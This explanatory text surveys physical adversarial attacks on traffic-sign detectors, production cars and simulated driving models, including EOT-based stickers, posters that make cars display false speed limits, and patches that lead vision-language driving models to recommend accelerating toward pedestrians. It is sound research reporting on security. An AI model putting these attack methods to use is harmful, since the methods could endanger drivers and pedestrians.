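The cat and the turtle fooled Inception v3, a classifier, whereas a car needs a detector. By the autumn of 2017, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues had also presented the Illinois group with a challenge closer to driving. Their altered stop signs kept fooling a model from many positions, including from a moving car. In October, Lu and colleagues replied that those signs had also fooled only a classifier.

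### Cropped signs and whole scenes

Evtimov and colleagues photographed a stop sign from various distances and angles and computed a single perturbation that worked on average across the photographs. One version was a poster that covered the whole sign and looked like a faded stop sign, and another was a set of stickers for parts of the sign. To test them, the team cropped each picture to the sign, resized the crop to 32 by 32 pixels and gave it to a classifier.

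Lu and colleagues thought the cropping had made the attack much easier. Evtimov and colleagues had not explained how tightly they cropped, but if the crops fitted the sign closely, resizing them would make near and distant signs the same size and remove much of the slant. The perturbation would then hardly have to tolerate changes of viewpoint.

A detector has to find the sign for itself, and it rarely places the box exactly. Researchers score a box by its overlap with the true one:

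overlap = area inside both boxes ÷ area inside either box

Under a common standard, a detection counts as correct if the overlap between the detector's box and the sign is 0.5. A box of the right size that sits a third of the sign's width too far to the left meets this standard, because the box and the sign share two thirds of the sign's area and together cover four thirds of it. The part of the detector that chooses the label may therefore receive a sign with one edge missing and a strip of background on the other side, and the error can change from frame to frame. Lu and colleagues speculated that these shifts would disrupt an adversarial pattern. They added that YOLO also uses the sign's surroundings, which a close crop removes, and that it bases each prediction on at least 64 by 64 pixels, so an attacker might have to alter more pixels.

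They then ran YOLO and a second standard detector, Faster R-CNN, on Evtimov and colleagues' own pictures and videos. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. The group gave no counts and considered the effect too strong to need a significance test.

This result does not settle whether detectors are hard to attack. Evtimov and colleagues had computed their perturbations against small sign classifiers, so testing the signs on detectors was a transfer attack, meaning an attack on a model other than the one it was designed to fool. Such attacks often fail, and that may be the only reason the signs did not fool the detectors. Lu and colleagues wrote only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fools a detector, and did not claim that detectors were immune.

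They also found it puzzling that a pattern could stay adversarial across a range of angles and sizes. The network's errors would have to follow the way an object's appearance changes as the camera moves, and they saw no good evidence that networks learn to make errors so consistently. They thought close cropping was a simpler explanation, but it does not explain the turtle, because cropping a photograph cannot undo a rotation that brings a different side of the object into view.

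### Attacks designed for detectors

The narrow claim held for about two months, until Lu, Sibai and Fabry released their attack in December, which fooled both detectors. Their physical signs needed what they called "extreme patterns" to work consistently, and the attack could make the detector miss a stop sign but could not make it report a chosen false label. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) objected that the perturbation was very large and that even people had trouble seeing the sign against the test background.

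Chen and colleagues adapted EOT to Faster R-CNN. This detector first proposes regions of the picture that may contain an object and then labels each region. Several regions usually cover the same sign, so an attacker has to change the label in all of them. For an original sign s and a target label y′, they looked for the altered sign s′ that solves

minimise E<sub>b∼B, t∼T</sub> [ (1/m) Σ<sub>i</sub> L<sub>i</sub>(M<sub>t</sub>(b, s′), y′) ] + c ‖s′ − s‖₂²

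Here M<sub>t</sub>(b, s′) is the picture made by resizing, rotating or moving the sign and pasting it onto a background photograph b. The detector proposes m regions in that picture, and L<sub>i</sub> measures how far the output for region i is from the target label. The last term penalises visible changes to the sign, and c sets its weight.

Averaging over regions accounts for shifting boxes, because each region frames the sign a little differently. Averaging over backgrounds similarly accounts for context. Faster R-CNN discards overlapping regions by a rule that gives no usable gradient, so Chen and colleagues ran the detector at each step, treated the surviving regions as fixed, and computed the gradient for the labelling stage alone. They changed only the red part of the sign so that people could still read the white lettering.

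For the road test, the researchers put an altered sign beside a real one in a car park and drove toward both from about 60 m away, filming at 24 frames a second. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame of all three videos.

| Label the attacker wanted | Frames | Altered sign read as a stop sign | Read as something else | Nothing detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
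| Sports ball | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| None in particular | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

This test is close to the drive-by test of July 2017, but its sign was designed to fool the detector and to work from changing viewpoints. The real sign is a useful control because it rules out distance as the reason the detector missed the altered one. The Illinois group's majority vote would not have recovered the stop sign in any of the three videos.

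The attack was weaker at steep angles. In indoor photographs from 15 positions, the detector labelled the "person" sign a person 87% of the time, but all three altered signs failed at 60 degrees. Chen and colleagues attributed this to leaving that kind of distortion out of the optimisation.

Evtimov's team had also moved on to detectors. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) attacked YOLO v2, which predicts 1,805 boxes for each picture. The Illinois group had pushed down YOLO's entire output, but Eykholt and colleagues lowered only the highest stop-sign probability in any box. They also varied the sign's size, position and perspective during the optimisation. Their poster fooled YOLO v2 in 72.5% of outdoor frames and their stickers in 63.5%, at distances of up to about 9 m.

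By late 2018, attacks on detectors had largely refuted the argument that detectors are safe because of how they work. However, it was still difficult to make an attack designed for one detector work on another, as an attacker without a carmaker's software would need to do. Chen and colleagues tested the "person" sign on seven other detectors, using the 15 indoor positions. Four detectors still found a stop sign in at least 11 of the photographs, while the other three did so in four or fewer. The sign with no particular target did worse, as six of the seven detectors found a stop sign in every photograph of it. Eykholt and colleagues' poster, made for YOLO v2, fooled Faster R-CNN in 85.9% of frames indoors but only 40.2% outdoors.

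### Hiding signs from production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four production car models from brands that sell well in the United States. They used hiding attacks, which are meant to make a system miss a real sign. They had no access to the cars' software, so they computed three published attacks, including the one by Evtimov's team, against two public detectors. They put the resulting stickers on a stop sign and a 25 mph speed-limit sign, then drove toward each sign at 5 mph and checked whether the car displayed it.

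Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, which gave five functions to attack. The researchers used three attack methods and two source detectors against each function, for a total of 30 combinations, and tried each combination three times. Two combinations worked every time, both against the same car's stop-sign function, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer to other models in the papers that introduced the attacks.

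Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars kept signs in memory. To check, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars had retained the sign. Once such a car has detected a sign, it retains it until it has passed the sign's position, no matter how many later frames the attack spoils.

Memory has the opposite effect on an appearing attack, which tries to make the system report a sign that isn't there. If a car has m separate chances to detect the sign, and the attack works with probability x each time, independently of the others, then

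hiding succeeds with probability x<sup>m</sup>

appearing succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − x)<sup>m</sup>

The difference becomes large over 20 chances. The table compares this kind of memory with a majority vote over the same 20 frames.

| Attack | Success in each frame | Overall success against a majority vote | Overall success against memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | 90% | over 99.9% | 12% |
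| Appearing | 10% | under 0.1% | 88% |

Hiding a sign from a car that remembers the signs it has detected is much harder than beating the vote proposed in 2017, because the attack has to work in every frame rather than in most of them. But this memory also makes the car more vulnerable to false signs.

Real frames are not independent, however, because two pictures taken a twentieth of a second apart are nearly identical. An attack that works in one will usually work in the next. If all 20 frames succeeded or failed together, the overall rates would return to 90% and 10%. Wang and colleagues thought two to five chances were realistic for an ordinary approach. With five, the hiding attack in the table would succeed 59% of the time and the appearing attack 41%.

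They also estimated how memory would affect published hiding attacks when the attacker has the detector's weights. The method of Evtimov's team hid a stop sign from YOLO v2 in 57% of frames on average, but its estimated success against a system with memory was 6.6%. It worked in every frame at 25 to 30 m and in just 10% of frames at 5 to 10 m. The Illinois group's majority vote had relied on the opposite pattern. Some of the success at long range may come from YOLO's ordinary trouble with small signs, but in this case detections in the nearby frames would have protected the car.

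Memory can't be the whole explanation for the 28 failures. All six attacks on the one car that did not retain signs failed, and the one car that the researchers fooled did retain them. Failed transfer fits this pattern better, because a perturbation that has no effect on a car's detector fails whether or not the car retains signs. The evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers judged a stop-sign attack by whether the car displayed the sign before passing it, so a brief detection may have been enough to defeat the attack even without memory.

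### Making production cars report false signs

The strongest result against real cars comes from an appearing attack. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image-generating model to make patterns that look like street art or a logo but that a detector classifies as a road sign. They placed printed posters either ahead of the car or off to the side, and drove vehicles from two leading brands past them ten times in each scenario. The cars displayed the false sign, a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing warning, in 97% of passes. The researchers cleared each car's memory between passes so that one success could not affect the next pass.

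Memory should have helped this attack, but the attack may have worked well without much of that help. When Ma and colleagues tested a stop-sign pattern on six public detectors other than the one used to make it, the detectors read it as a stop sign in 64% to 100% of frames. Most of the earlier signs transferred far less well. The gap between 97% and Wang and colleagues' 6.7% therefore reflects a newer method and different test cars, as well as the advantage of an appearing attack over a hiding one.

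Both studies recorded what the cars displayed to the driver, and neither showed a production car braking or failing to brake because of an altered sign. Ma and colleagues tested braking only in simulation, where their pattern caused an unnecessary stop in all ten runs.

### Newer driving models in simulation

Some newer systems have no separate sign detector to attack and go directly from camera images to a path or a driving decision. The evidence about them so far comes from simulation. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) studied four learned planners, which score a fixed list of possible paths and choose the highest. With full access to the models, the researchers used EOT to optimise one patch for each planner and pasted it digitally onto other vehicles in the camera images. The most vulnerable planner's collision rate rose from 1.3% to 13.6%, compared with 2.2% for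 a patch of random texture. The rates for the other three rose from 9.3% to 10.7%, from 2.6% to 9.1% and from 0.7% to 2.9%. None of the planners checked the chosen path for safety afterwards. A car with an independent check might reject some of the dangerous paths, so these figures don't translate directly into a risk on the road.

Other researchers have attacked vision-language models, which take in images and answer in words. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) put patches on a simulated bus shelter and a simulated billboard. Three driving models recommended the unsafe action the attacker wanted, such as accelerating toward a pedestrian, in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames. Without the patches, the models gave inappropriate recommendations in 4% to 6% of frames. The errors lasted six to eight consecutive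 frames, or about three to four seconds, long enough to defeat a majority vote over a few frames.

Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, found that a patch made for one of the three models kept 73% to 91% of its success on another. Patches transferred better between models with related image-processing components. If carmakers build on the same few components, an attacker may not need to know which model a car uses. However, nobody in these studies printed a patch or drove a real car past one.

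### The simpler attack

Attackers may have little reason to use adversarial images against cars. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, pointed out that an attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. This requires no knowledge of machine learning and works from every distance and angle. Wind also blows signs over, so designers already have to make cars that stay safe when a sign is missing. A car that does this reliably is also protected against attacks that keep it from detecting a sign, however good those attacks become.

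Gilmer and colleagues concede that a less noticeable attack may be easier for the attacker to deny and may go undiscovered for longer. People are likely to report a fallen stop sign, but an altered one that they can still read may stay up and affect every car with the same software. However, making the attack subtler also makes it less reliable. When Chen and colleagues made a fainter version of their "person" sign, its success rate indoors fell from 87% to 13%.

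Appearing attacks are a better reply, because removing a sign cannot make a car slow to 5 km/h on a motorway. Ma and colleagues add that the attacker doesn't have to touch a real sign and could put the pattern on a billboard, the back of a vehicle or a piece of clothing. An ordinary counterfeit sign might also fool the car, and Gilmer and colleagues note that shops already sell T-shirts with road signs on them, so designers have to plan for some false signs anyway. But human drivers can recognise which sign a counterfeit imitates, whereas only 21% of the 121 people Ma and colleagues surveyed took the adversarial pattern for a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. The pattern could still attract notice, since only 41% thought they would be likely to come across such an image in daily life.
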